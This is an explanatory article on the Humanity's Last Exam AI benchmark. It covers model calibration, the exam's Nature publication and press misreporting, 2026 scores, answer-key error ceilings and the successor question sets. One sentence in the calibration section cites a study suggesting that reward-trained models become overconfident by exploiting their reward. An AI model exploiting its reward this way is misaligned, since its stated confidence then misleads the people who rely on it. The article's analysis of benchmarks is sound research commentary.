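Other results on the exam also suggest that a model's confidence is of some use in judging its answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent gained 2.8 points when the company kept the most confident of up to eight attempts at each question. If its confidence had been meaningless, this would have been no better than picking an attempt at random. Tang and colleagues' ReThinker system relied on how improbable the model's own words were, but they did not test whether this is a better guide than stated confidence.

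Studies using questions that did not go through HLE's filter or depend on its answer key also found overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material. GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap is much smaller than the gaps on HLE, as one would expect on questions it can usually answer.

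*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score improves when a model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Scores were generally better for larger models and with more reasoning. Two models did better than the human tester, though one person is a weak standard of comparison.

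How well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures seems to depend on the task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 after an audit and asked the model to settle the other 87. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, higher than the HLE figure, even though the problems were unsolved and the model made the estimates before attempting them.

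*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found stated confidence much less informative on a narrow task, guessing writers' ages. For five of six frontier models, confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a figure of 90% was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct. One possible cause the study cites is that training models to maximise a reward tends to make them overconfident, because they learn to exploit the reward, whereas models that learn by imitating examples tend to be fairly well calibrated.

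## Publication in Nature and the press coverage that followed, January to March 2026

*Nature* published the organisers' paper online on 28 January 2026, a year after the exam's release. The highest score in the paper was 25.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-5, but the exam's leaderboard already listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38.3%. Much of the press coverage came a month later and followed a press release from Texas A&M University, where one of the contributors teaches. Several headlines said AI was failing the exam. That was defensible for models without tools, but at least one article also presented models from 2024 as the best available.

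### From submission to publication

*Nature* received *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* on 7 May 2025, accepted it on 25 November and published it nine weeks later.

Scores kept rising in the meantime. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 20.3% without tools when *Nature* received the paper, and Google announced 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro a week before the acceptance. The launch scores were out of date long before then. McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, reported OpenAI's result with web access on 12 February 2025, less than three weeks after the release.

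The organisers revised the paper during review. GPT-5 came out three months after they submitted it, so they must have added its score later. They also cite three papers from October 2025, one proposing a definition of artificial general intelligence and two presenting tests of economically useful work.

The Nature paper kept some of its earlier text. The section on limitations still begins by saying that "present-day LLMs achieve very low accuracy on HLE", although the results table shows GPT-5 answering a quarter of the questions correctly. The opening chart compares the exam with older benchmarks using only GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. A reporter who read the abstract and this chart would have concluded that the best models scored below 10%. A note under the results table does refer readers to the exam's website for newer scores.

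### A consortium as author

The byline lists only the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the "HLE Contributors Consortium". Individual names appear at the end of the article, with 10 under the Center for AI Safety and more than 70 under Scale AI, whereas the preprint by Phan and colleagues named 19 organisers from the two together. The additional Scale names may include people who reviewed or audited questions, since the two organisations provided staff or money for that work, but the article does not describe each person's role. It credits Long Phan, Alice Gatti, Ziwen Han and Nathaniel Li with leading the project.

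Contributors could join the consortium by having a question accepted for any version of the dataset, or by helping with corrections or evaluations. An author's questions may therefore have been removed from the public set or never have been in it. One engineer, who described his experience in *Humanity's Last Exam has been Published on Nature. An Unexpected Consortium Authorship*, submitted two questions on transport in 2025, months after the original deadline, so they probably went into the second private set. The original call for questions offered co-authorship, but he had not known that a paper was planned. He learned of the *Nature* article from an email in early 2026.

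Another contributor was also surprised. In *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, published on Economist Writing Every Day, he called the new title "more generic" than the old one.

The organisers write that contributors came from more than 500 institutions, but the article lists 397 affiliations, including the two organisers and a single entry for all the independent researchers. The larger figure may include every institution that contributors entered when they submitted questions, even if they did not become authors.

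The authors declare no competing interests. This is surprising, because Scale AI sells data to AI developers and the authors' affiliations include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Hendrycks had also advised xAI, whose models the exam ranks. None of this suggests that anyone altered a score, but the article does not mention Scale's business or Hendrycks's advisory role.

### What changed from the preprint

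| | Preprint, January 2025 | *Nature*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Humanity's Last Exam | A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities |
| Public questions | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Kind of test | The "final" closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind | An "expert-level" closed-ended academic benchmark |
| Best score on the full set | 9.1% (o1) | 25.3% (GPT-5) |
| Forecast | Above 50% is plausible by the end of 2025 | None |
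| What comes next | This may be the last academic exam that models need | The exam should hasten the move to open-ended tests |
| Rate of disputed answers | None | 15.4% |

The article gives the name Humanity's Last Exam only once in its main text, to explain the abbreviation HLE. Phan and colleagues called the benchmark final in their first abstract. Repeating that would also have been awkward by 2026, because the organisers were announcing a replacement, HLE-Rolling, which they planned to keep updating.

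*Nature* accepted the paper five weeks before the forecast's deadline and published it four weeks after. By then, models without tools had fallen short of 50%. Cutting the forecast avoided printing an expired prediction, but it also removed the clearest sign that the organisers had expected scores to rise quickly. They still warn that models often go from near-zero to near-perfect scores on a benchmark in a short time.

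The longest addition is the discussion of disputed answers, including the reply to FutureHouse. One revision of the preprint has the same 15.4% disagreement rate as the article but attributes it to expert reviewers who audited 300 questions, whereas in the article students audited two samples of 200. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about four points, compared with five for a sample of 200. The change from experts to students also makes "expert disagreement rate" a less obvious name for the result, even though the students settled their objections with the questions' authors.

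*Nature* thanks its anonymous reviewers and makes their reports available, but the article does not list the changes they requested. FutureHouse's criticism is the obvious reason for the reply to it, which the organisers had already published in their September 2025 preprint, midway through the review. Journals often ask authors to tone down words such as "final", so a reviewer or an editor may have asked for the new title and abstract, but the organisers could equally have decided on them alone.

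### The first reports

The paper has about a thousand authors in 50 countries, so newsrooms and universities in many places could write about a local contributor. Before the embargo ended, the Australian Science Media Centre, which supplies research news to journalists, prepared a notice that listed ten Australian universities. Byford, in *AIs fail 'Humanity's Last Exam' on the cutting edge of human knowledge*, wrote that AI models had received "what can only be described as a fail mark". She reported that GPT-5 had the highest score, 25.3%, and that many models scored below 10%. In the paper's table, six of the eight models did.

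This summarized the paper fairly but gave a poor picture of the state of AI. A University of Sydney commentary published the same month also described AI as failing, but it used the leaderboard's top score of 38.3%. Australian readers could therefore find two top scores, 13 points apart, under similar headlines.

Coverage in Vietnam focused on Long Phan, then 25. *Vietnamese engineer co-leads Nature paper introducing Humanity's Last Exam for AI* (Linh and Nga, 2026) correctly described him as a co-leader of the study. It also said the project came from an idea of Elon Musk's, but in Hendrycks's account Musk only complained about easy tests.

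Live Science handled the dates best. It made clear which scores dated from the benchmark's launch, then gave Gemini 3 Deep Think's 48.4% without tools as the record on 12 February 2026. It also quoted the forecast of 50%, which is not in the *Nature* article, so the writer must also have looked at the preprint.

The article gave o1's launch score as 8.3%, which matches neither the original 9.1% nor the revised 8.0%. It also said that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, but the *Nature* paper reports no test of human experts on the exam.

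### The Texas A&M release

On 25 February, four weeks after the paper was published, Texas A&M University announced that Humanity's Last Exam "has begun", although the exam had been released 13 months earlier. The press release was about Tung Nguyen, who teaches computer science at the university and wrote 73 of the 2,500 public questions, the second-highest number for any contributor.

Texas A&M University's release presented the scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1 as "early results", and then put the newest models at around 40% to 50%. A copy that a press-release service posted the same day already included the sentence about the newest models, so the university did not add it later as a correction. Anyone who rewrote the release therefore had a roughly current figure to use.

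Other parts of the release, however, made it easy to remember the low scores and miss how much the latest models had improved on the first ones. Before giving any scores, the university wrote that "current AI systems consistently fail" the exam. It then described how the organisers had designed the exam to be just beyond AI's reach and added "And it worked", in a paragraph that ended with models scoring up to 50%. Nguyen said that the gap between AI and human intelligence "remains wide".

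The release also contained several errors:

- It said the organisers removed a question if any AI system could answer it. For multiple-choice questions, one of the models in the filter was allowed to be right.
- It said the organisers kept most of the questions hidden. They had published 2,500 and kept a smaller private set from the original collection.
- It credited the paper with the remark that exams designed for humans do not necessarily measure "intelligence". The paper does not make that remark. The closest passage says that high accuracy alone would not suggest artificial general intelligence.

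The most consequential problem with the university's release was that it called the exam's creators a "global consortium" without naming the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI. Nguyen was the only person it named, so a writer relying on the release alone could easily mistake him for a leader of the project.

### How other sites used the release

Some outlets overstated the role of Nguyen or Texas A&M. The magazine Lab Manager reported that Nguyen had partly led the project. On 3 March, The Brighter Side of News published *Humanity's last exam, the test that modern AI still struggles to pass*, which correctly credited nearly 1,000 experts in its body but said in its opening summary that Texas A&M had developed the exam. The blog climateerinvest (2026) copied that summary on 15 March. It presented the exam as "new" and the work of one university, although two other organisations had released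 it more than a year earlier.

SciTechDaily ran a reworded version on 28 February and credited it to the university in the byline. The Debrief built its article around a quotation from Nguyen and headed one section "an Exam Beyond AI's Reach". By then even models without tools were answering almost half of the questions correctly. A weather site claimed in its headline that scientists had built "the hardest AI test in history" and that "even the best models are failing it".

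The website Neuroscience News had the clearest case of old results presented as current. It reprinted the release and added a summary saying that "top AI models like GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 struggle significantly", though both models dated from 2024. The page contradicted itself, because further down the summary called the scores of 3% to 8% "early performance" and said that Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled to exceed 50%.

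The site's staff also wrote that humans "excel" on the exam and that an expert would easily answer the questions in their own field. The paper has no human scores to support either claim. The organisers estimate that about 15% of the official answers are open to dispute, so even a specialist could be marked wrong.

The table compares statements on several of these pages with the best full-set scores that developers or the organisers had reported by then.

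| Date in 2026 | Source | What it told readers | Best without tools | Best with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Byford | AI fails; the highest score is 25.3% | 38.3% | 53.0% |
| January | University of Sydney | AI is failing; the highest score is 38.3% | 38.3% | 53.0% |
| 12 February (date of the score) | Live Science | The highest score is 48.4% | 48.4% | 55.0% |
| 25 February | Texas A&M University | AI fails; the newest models score 40% to 50% | 48.4% | 55.0% |
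| 25 February or later | Neuroscience News | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are top models and struggle | At least 48.4% | At least 55.0% |
| 3 March | The Brighter Side of News | Today's models fail most of the exam | 48.4% | 55.0% |

The exam has no pass mark, so whether a model "fails" depends on the mark a writer uses. With a pass mark of 50%, every model without tools was still failing at the start of March, though Deep Think was only narrowly below it. By that standard, The Brighter Side of News was right about models without tools but wrong about the best models with tools.

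If Deep Think got no credit on the 15.4% of questions with disputed answers, it answered about 57% of the rest correctly (48.4 / 0.846). The best model without tools would then already have passed 50% on the undisputed questions two weeks before the university's release.

The delay in publishing the paper and the reuse of the release caused different mistakes. The delay explains Byford's figure, since she summarised a paper whose newest model was almost six months old. It also made a year-old exam look new, because reporters usually treat a paper's publication as the start of the story. But it cannot explain why Neuroscience News called GPT-4o a top model, when both the paper and the release contained much higher scores. That mistake more likely happened because the release gave three precise launch scores before a vague range for the latest models, and the summary's writer chose the precise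 ones.

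## Scores and successor question sets, April to December 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on the exam with tools, 15.5 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's score in March. Errors in the answer key mean that even a perfect solver might score only about 85%. By then the organisers had issued two revised question sets, HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, had replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its main index.

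### The record since April

Zoom collected the April scores in the table from developers' announcements, and the May scores come from LLM Stats, a website that compares models. *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*, a blog post by ddxgz, gives both scores for Claude Opus 4.8. The August scores are from the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* by Artificial Analysis, which ran the tests itself. Anthropic published the November score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The December scores are from the leaderboard run by Phan and colleagues.

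| Date in 2026 | Model (developer) | Questions | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Full set | Yes | 54.7% |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Full set | Yes | 54.0% |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Full set | Yes | 52.2% |
| By May | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Full set | Yes | 64.7% |
| By May | Muse Spark (Meta) | Full set | Not stated | 58.4% |
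| By May | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Full set | Not stated | 57.2% |
| By August | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Full set | No | 49.8% |
| By August | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Full set | Yes | 57.9% |
| August | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Text only | No | 55.5% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Text only | No | 54.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Full set | Yes | 74.2% |
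| December | First place on the organisers' board | Full set | No | 54.8% |
| December | Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | Full set | No | 46.1% |

The models probably used tools for the two scores with no stated setting. LLM Stats lists Mythos Preview at 64.7%, its score with tools. A score of 57.2% with tools would put GPT-5.5 Pro about as far above GPT-5.5 as GPT-5.4 Pro was above GPT-5.4.

If so, OpenAI's scores on the exam hardly changed that spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.1 points more than GPT-5.4, a difference of two or three questions, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.5 points less than GPT-5.4 Pro. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

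In April, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored close to the standard closed models. It scored 3.8 points more than Kimi K2.5 had in January and 0.7 points less than Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released four days earlier. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 53.4% in February. The differences among all four companies' models were small enough that the sample of questions could explain them. Mythos Preview scored about ten points higher than these models.

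The table has no scores for the newest OpenAI and Google models, so it shows how high scores have risen but not which company leads.

OpenRouter's 77.4% for Claude Opus 5 in August was higher than Fable 5.2's score, but it came from a small sample of text questions. Artificial Analysis's 55.5% for Fable 5 may include some answers from the older Opus 4.8, which was used as a fallback in the test.

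### How high a score can go

If experts dispute a share d of the official answers, and a share w of those are actually wrong, the noise ceiling (the highest score a perfect solver could expect) is

1 − d × w

The organisers estimate d at 15.4%. Nobody knows w for the exam as a whole. The table shows what different values of w would mean for Fable 5.2, assuming it got no credit where the official answer was wrong.

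| Disputed answers that are wrong | Ceiling | Fable 5.2's share of the questions with correct keys | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 25.8 |
| Half | 92.3% | 80% | 18.1 |
| All | 84.6% | 88% | 10.4 |

A score of 74.2% could therefore mean that the model fails one question in four, or only one in eight. Given its margin of error, d could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, which would put the lowest ceiling in the table between 80% and 90%.

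A ceiling of 84.6% makes the remaining room for improvement seem smaller. When Opus 4.8 came out, ddxgz wrote that its scores left "some head room" compared with older tests on which models score above 90%. With tools, Opus 4.8 was about 27 points below that ceiling and 42 points below 100%.

The ceiling could also be lower than the organisers' figures suggest, because their reviewers may have missed some errors. Zhai and colleagues' corrections changed the problem or the official answer in about 26% of the text questions. If a perfect solver would have been marked wrong on all of those, the ceiling would be about 74%, and Fable 5.2 would already have reached it. But some must have been answerable as published, because the seven models tested got between 8% and 20% of them right before the corrections.

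High scores also limit how many answers in the key can be wrong. One audit, *Humanity's Last Hallucination*, put the error rate at 47% or more. If that rate held for the whole exam, a model that solved every sound question would score 53%. To reach 74.2%, it would also have to match the key's wrong answers on 45% of the faulty questions, which is very unlikely unless it had seen the key.

### Why the leaders are hard to tell apart

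Suppose 385 of the 2,500 official answers (15.4%) are wrong. One model solves 90% of the other questions and a second solves 94%, so the second makes 40% fewer mistakes, 127 instead of about 212. But both models are also marked wrong on the 385 questions with wrong official answers, so they score 76.1% and 79.5%, and the second has only 14% fewer questions marked wrong.

The faulty questions may affect some models more than others. A model that matches 15% of the wrong answers in the answer key, perhaps because it finds the same misleading web page as the question's author, gains 2.3 points. The margin of error for the difference between two scores near 74% is 2.4 points. A lead of this size could therefore come from chance or from matching errors in the answer key.

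A score well above 84.6% would mean either that many of the disputed answers are correct or that the model had learned or found the published answer key.

A judge model that wrongly rejects correct answers can now distort scores more than it could in 2025. When GPT-4o got 68 questions right, the main danger was that the judge would accept wrong answers. Fable 5.2 got about 1,855 right, so wrongly rejecting 2% of those would lower its score by 1.5 points. Testers also use different judges. The organisers' leaderboard uses o3-mini, while Artificial Analysis replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores on its overall index rose slightly after that update, which also changed the marking of other tests.

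Question-by-question results would make small differences easier to read. If two models answer the same 2,500 questions and only one of them is right on 200, the margin of error for the gap between their scores is

1.96 × √200 / 2,500 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 points, less than half the usual figure. The calculation needs each model's result on every question, and the two overall scores are not enough.

Models without tools are further from the ceiling, but most of the leading ones are close together. In December, the top model on the organisers' board was 8.3 points ahead of the second. The next five models, which scored between 44.3% and 46.5%, shared second place under the board's ranking rule. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which approaches 1 as the gap between first and fifth place closes, is about 0.34 for this board. Without the leader it would be 0.95, so the exam still separates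 the top five mainly because one model is unusually strong.

The effort setting can affect a score as much as the choice of model. In August, Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 55.5%. Claude Opus 5 was second with 54.9% at its maximum effort setting and third with 54.4% at the setting below. With 2,158 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two of these scores is about three points.

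### HLE-Diamond

By October 2026, the organisers had released HLE-Diamond, a set of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, they cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities. The score ceiling is probably higher than on the original set, but how much higher is unknown because the company's description gives no error rate for the new answer key.

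About 27% of the questions in HLE-Diamond include images (272 of 1,000), compared with 14% in the original set (342 of 2,500). If every question came from the original public set, the organisers kept 80% of the image questions and only 34% of the text questions, perhaps because they wanted more images. They may instead have added image questions from elsewhere. Artificial Analysis calls HLE-Diamond both a "subset" and an "updated" version, so either is possible.

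Artificial Analysis runs the test without tools. It follows the organisers' instructions for the model and the judge, and uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. It reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in its October announcement of version 5 of its index.

That score is not comparable with the 74.2% of Fable 5.2, a different model that used tools and answered different questions. It is 13 points above the 54.9% of Opus 5, which is from the same company and was also tested without tools. But even that gap is weak evidence of how much the model improved, because removing faulty questions would have raised Opus 5's score without any change to the model. If all the disputed answers were wrong and Opus 5 had got no credit on them, it would have scored about 65% on the rest (54.9 / 0.846). If half were wrong, it would have scored about 59%.

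The organisers may also have removed questions that were too easy, or chosen harder ones, which would instead lower scores. Measuring the combined effect would require testing the same model on both sets under the same conditions.

Artificial Analysis used only the text questions from the original exam, so that it could compare all models fairly. HLE-Diamond marks every model on all 1,000 questions, and models that cannot read images receive only the text of the image questions. Such a model would score 45% if it got 60% of the text questions right and correctly guessed 5% of the others, 15 points below its score on text alone. This mainly affects text-only models, such as the DeepSeek models that earlier testers could try only on text questions.

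Scores on the smaller set are also less precise. A score of 68% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of 2.9 points, and a score on either half of the set has a margin of about four points. Whether a cleaner but smaller exam separates two models better depends on how good the models are. The table compares the full set, assuming 15.4% of its answers are wrong, with 1,000 equally hard questions whose answers are all correct.

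| Sound questions the two models solve | Gap on the full set (margin of error) | Gap on 1,000 clean questions (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 74% | 3.4 points (2.7) | 4.0 points (3.9) |
| 90% and 94% | 3.4 points (2.3) | 4.0 points (2.4) |

At the lower level, the full set separates the models more clearly despite its errors, because it has more questions. HLE-Diamond, the clean set, separates them slightly better at the higher level, so its advantage should grow as models improve. Its cleaner answer key also gives models less credit for repeating an author's mistake, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

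### The original exam leaves an index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score for each model. The original exam counted for 10% of that score until October 2026, when Artificial Analysis replaced it with HLE-Diamond, at the same weight, in version 5.0. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now labels the original exam "Legacy", a category for tests that the company has retired or replaced in the index but keeps for comparison with older results.

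Artificial Analysis lists the change in its version history but gives no reason for it. When the company dropped GPQA Diamond in September, it called that test saturated and said it was giving more weight to private questions "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

HLE-Diamond most likely replaced the original exam because its answer key is cleaner. Neither of the other two reasons fits very well. The best score on the company's August leaderboard was 55.5%, far below any likely ceiling. Gaming is a fair concern, because the original questions have been public since January 2025, but HLE-Diamond is public too. The rest of the index did become harder to game. According to Artificial Analysis, tests with private questions or answers rose from 45% of the index in version 4.3 to 60% in version 5.

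The change makes index scores harder to compare over time. If a model scored 55% on the original exam and 68% on HLE-Diamond, the switch alone would add 1.3 points to its index score. Version 5.0 also changed several other tests, so the net effect could be quite different.

The switch may also reduce the number of independent scores on the original exam. Artificial Analysis says it still runs GPQA Diamond on new models, but doesn't say the same about HLE. Others still use the original. Anthropic reported Fable 5.2's score on it in November, a month after the switch, and the organisers' leaderboard listed Sonnet 5.5 as a new entry.

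### HLE-Rolling

HLE-Rolling is a separate copy of the exam that the organisers keep revising, while the original 2,500 questions stay fixed. The version of 17 September 2026 includes the harder questions from the private set and a year of corrections based on internal checks and comments from outside experts. HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers a test to move to when models "begin to hit the noise ceiling" on the original.

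Revising an exam can keep it useful for longer, but it also changes scores for reasons unrelated to the models. Suppose an exam has 2,500 questions, and the organisers replace 100 that a model usually gets right with 100 harder ones. If the model got 90 of the old questions right and gets 30 of the new ones right, its score drops by 2.4 percentage points. If the organisers also correct wrong answer keys for 200 other questions, and the model's correct answers on those rise from 20 to 140, its score rises by 4.8 points. Together, the two revisions raise the same model's score by 2.4 points.

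Scores on HLE-Rolling are comparable only if they come from the same dated version. To show a trend over time, a tester would have to rerun older models on each new version, which may be impossible once a developer has withdrawn them. The original HLE avoids this problem because its questions are fixed, and the organisers' leaderboard still ranked models on it in December.

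## What the scores say about machine intelligence

With tools, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, meaning it gave the official short answer to about three-quarters of the exam's questions. People disagree about what else such a score shows. That depends on whether the questions test reasoning or recall, how well humans would do on them, and whether skill at the exam carries over to other work.

### How people interpret a high score

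The organisers' paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, says that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and a command of cutting-edge science. It would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently or has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad ability comparable to a person's.

In *Creating Humanity's Last Exam*, an interview on the University of Delaware's news site UDaily, Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist with one question on the exam, calls a good score "a necessary, but not a sufficient criterion" for true intelligence. The organisers agree that a good score is not sufficient, but his claim that it is necessary is hard to defend. Nobody could do well on the whole exam, so no human would count as intelligent. The requirement makes more sense for a machine that is supposed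 to match experts in every field at once.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, deny that the scores measure intelligence at all. They argue that a good result on the bar exam predicts that a person will be a competent lawyer because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. A language model that passes has, in their view, shown only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, not that it understands the law. They add that developers tune their models to do well on leaderboards, so rising scores show only that the models have become better at answering this kind of question.

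Whether a model "understands" anything depends partly on what the word means, which no test result could settle. But the claim that exam skill does not carry over beyond exams can be tested, and results from 2026 bear on it.

Other critics object to the questions themselves. The website Science 2.0 called some of them "just obscure challenges", citing Biblical Hebrew pronunciation as an example. The Decoder reported that an audit by FutureHouse found others misleading or wrong. If such questions were typical, a higher score would mostly reflect knowing more facts or guessing better what the question writers meant.

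Optimists point to how fast scores have risen. In February 2025 Fortune reported that Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, said the achievements of OpenAI's Deep Research could look tiny if later models mastered the exam as fast as weaker models had mastered older tests. A Live Science headline a year later suggested that acing the exam might point to the first signs of AGI, although the article quoted the organisers' warning against that conclusion.

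Kate Olszewska, a product manager at Google DeepMind, thought her company could get full marks "pretty quickly" if it cared about nothing else, according to GB News' *Artificial intelligence ready to score full marks*. Her remark fits the optimists' view, but it also supports Riemer and Peter's argument. If a developer can raise the score by focusing on the exam, the score partly measures that focus. Full marks would require a model to reproduce the mistakes in the answer key.

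GB News also quoted Tung Nguyen, the contributor from Texas A&M University, who called the exam "one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence". If he is right, the gap has narrowed a great deal, because the best scores without tools have risen from 8% to about 55%. It would be inconsistent to treat low scores as evidence about intelligence and high ones as mere test performance. Riemer and Peter avoid this inconsistency because they argue that exam scores, whether high or low, are weak evidence about intelligence.

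### Recall and reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes reasoning from two simpler ways of getting an answer right, memorisation and what it calls comprehension. A model that relies on memorisation repeats text it has seen, almost word for word, and usually fails if the wording changes much. A model that relies on comprehension can still produce the fact when the question is worded differently, but it does not have to construct a solution. A model can pass many supposed reasoning tests through memorisation or comprehension.

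HLE has questions of all these kinds. The organisers' rules allowed questions on very specific topics, including trivia and local customs. One question, quoted by Live Science, is who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. The solver has to recall Jason's mother, then her father, then his father. Ancient authors disagree about who the mother was, so someone who knows the sources well may be less sure of the answer than someone who knows only one.

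The Hebrew example gives a verse from the Psalms and asks which syllables end in a consonant, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation. The solver has to know obscure facts from that research and also apply its rules to each word.

Schottdorf told UDaily that the organisers particularly wanted puzzles, obscure knowledge and niche subjects because these were unlikely to be in the models' training data and would therefore test reasoning better. This makes sense for a puzzle, which a solver can work out from familiar parts, but not for an isolated fact, which a solver either knows or has to look up. In his own question, Schottdorf shows an image of a poem and asks when its author was born. He says it is not hard for someone who can read the font and speaks the language.

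He also describes a question that depends much more on reasoning. You are standing on a beach at 10 o'clock in the morning, with the sun 12 degrees above the horizon. Where on Earth are you? The sun's height h depends on the latitude φ, the sun's position north or south of the equator δ, and the hour angle H, which is 15 degrees for each hour before or after solar noon:

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

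At an equinox δ is zero, so cos φ = sin 12° / cos 30° ≈ 0.24, and the latitude is about 76 degrees north or south. At the December solstice, the same observation gives about 50 degrees north. Schottdorf's version has no single answer because it leaves out the date, but he was only giving the general idea of such questions.

In his view, solving this takes a mental picture of the Earth moving around the sun, which models typically do not form. But a model or a student could get the right latitude from the formula without any such picture. The exam is graded only on the final answer, so a correct answer does not show how the solver reached it.

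The subject shares do put a limit on how much of a high score can come from facts about birds and tombstones. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. A model that got everything else right and all the mathematics wrong would score 59%, so Fable 5.2 must have answered at least 37% of the mathematics questions correctly:

(74.2 − 59) / 41 ≈ 0.37

The true figure is probably much higher, since the model is unlikely to have got everything else right. It may have taken some of these answers from published theorems that it remembered or found in a search. The result is still good evidence against the view that high scores come mainly from trivia. The same calculation sets no minimum for the tool-free record of 54.8%, because that score is below 59%.

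Some of the gains that models made on HLE by reasoning at greater length may be gains in recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that writing out intermediate steps also helps models answer simple factual questions, by making it easier to recall what they learned in training. On one set of such questions, the benefit was not clearly larger for those labelled complex than for the simple ones. This weakens the argument that the exam must test reasoning because reasoning models do so much better on it.

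Rewording the questions would help to separate memorised answers from the rest. *Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam* suggests giving each model the multiple-choice questions many times, with slightly different wording, to reduce the effect of luck. By the guide's definition, a model that had only memorised the answers should do noticeably worse as the wording moved further from the original. For exact-match questions, changing the numbers in a problem would be a stronger test, because the old answer would then be wrong.

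### The missing human score

The organisers write that low scores reveal "a marked gap" between models and "the expert human frontier", but they measured only the models. The students who audited the answer key worked through 400 questions in full, but the organisers published the rate of disputed answers, not the students' scores.

Tang and colleagues, who built the ReThinker system, write that human experts average more than 90% on HLE, and Live Science gives a figure of about 90%, but neither cites a measurement. The number may have come from MMLU, for which researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%. A score of 90% on HLE would be remarkable because errors in the answer key could limit even a perfect solver to about 85%.

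Experts scored much lower on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, where researchers did measure them. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of benchmarks adapted for AI agents, repeats the specialists' score of about 65% on GPQA and gives no human score for HLE. GPQA questions have four options, so a specialist who knew about 53% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 65%. Most HLE questions have no options, and many cover narrower topics, so specialists might score 50% or less on HLE questions from their own field, though this is only a guess.

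A human score would also depend on who took the exam. The Center for AI Policy wrote that most college students would not understand the questions. A student who guessed on every multiple-choice question would score about 5%. A mathematician who solved 60% of the mathematics questions and nothing else would score about 25%. Models almost certainly score higher on the whole exam than any single person could, because nobody knows enough subjects. It is unknown whether they also outscore specialists on questions in the specialists' own fields.

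A team of specialists could provide the missing comparison. If two specialists each spent an hour on each of 400 randomly chosen questions, the work would take 800 hours, which is within the range that the organisers' time estimates imply for the first round of review. The resulting score would have a margin of error of about five points. Finding the specialists would be harder than paying them, because some questions are so narrow that only the person who wrote them and a few others may be able to answer them.

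Even then, the comparison would have been unfair to the models of 2024, because contributors kept only questions that those models failed. Suppose experts and a model can each answer 500 of the same 1,000 questions, including 250 that both can answer. The filter removes the 500 questions that the model can answer. Experts can still answer 250 of the remaining 500, so they score 50% and the model scores zero, a gap created entirely by the filter.

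The organisers chose questions that existing models had failed, and they acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". The early results were therefore poor evidence that AI was far behind experts. This filter also makes the rise look steeper, because it pushed the starting scores close to zero, but it does not explain how later models came to answer more than half of the questions. New models tend to share old models' weaknesses, so the filter tends to make the exam harder for them too. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model is capable than the early low scores were that models were not.

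### Mathematics research

In June 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2025) that current systems were unlikely to make the scientific discoveries that some laboratories hoped for. He thought language models were good at producing plausible answers but lacked the creativity to ask original questions. HLE cannot test his view, because people wrote all its questions and already knew the answers.

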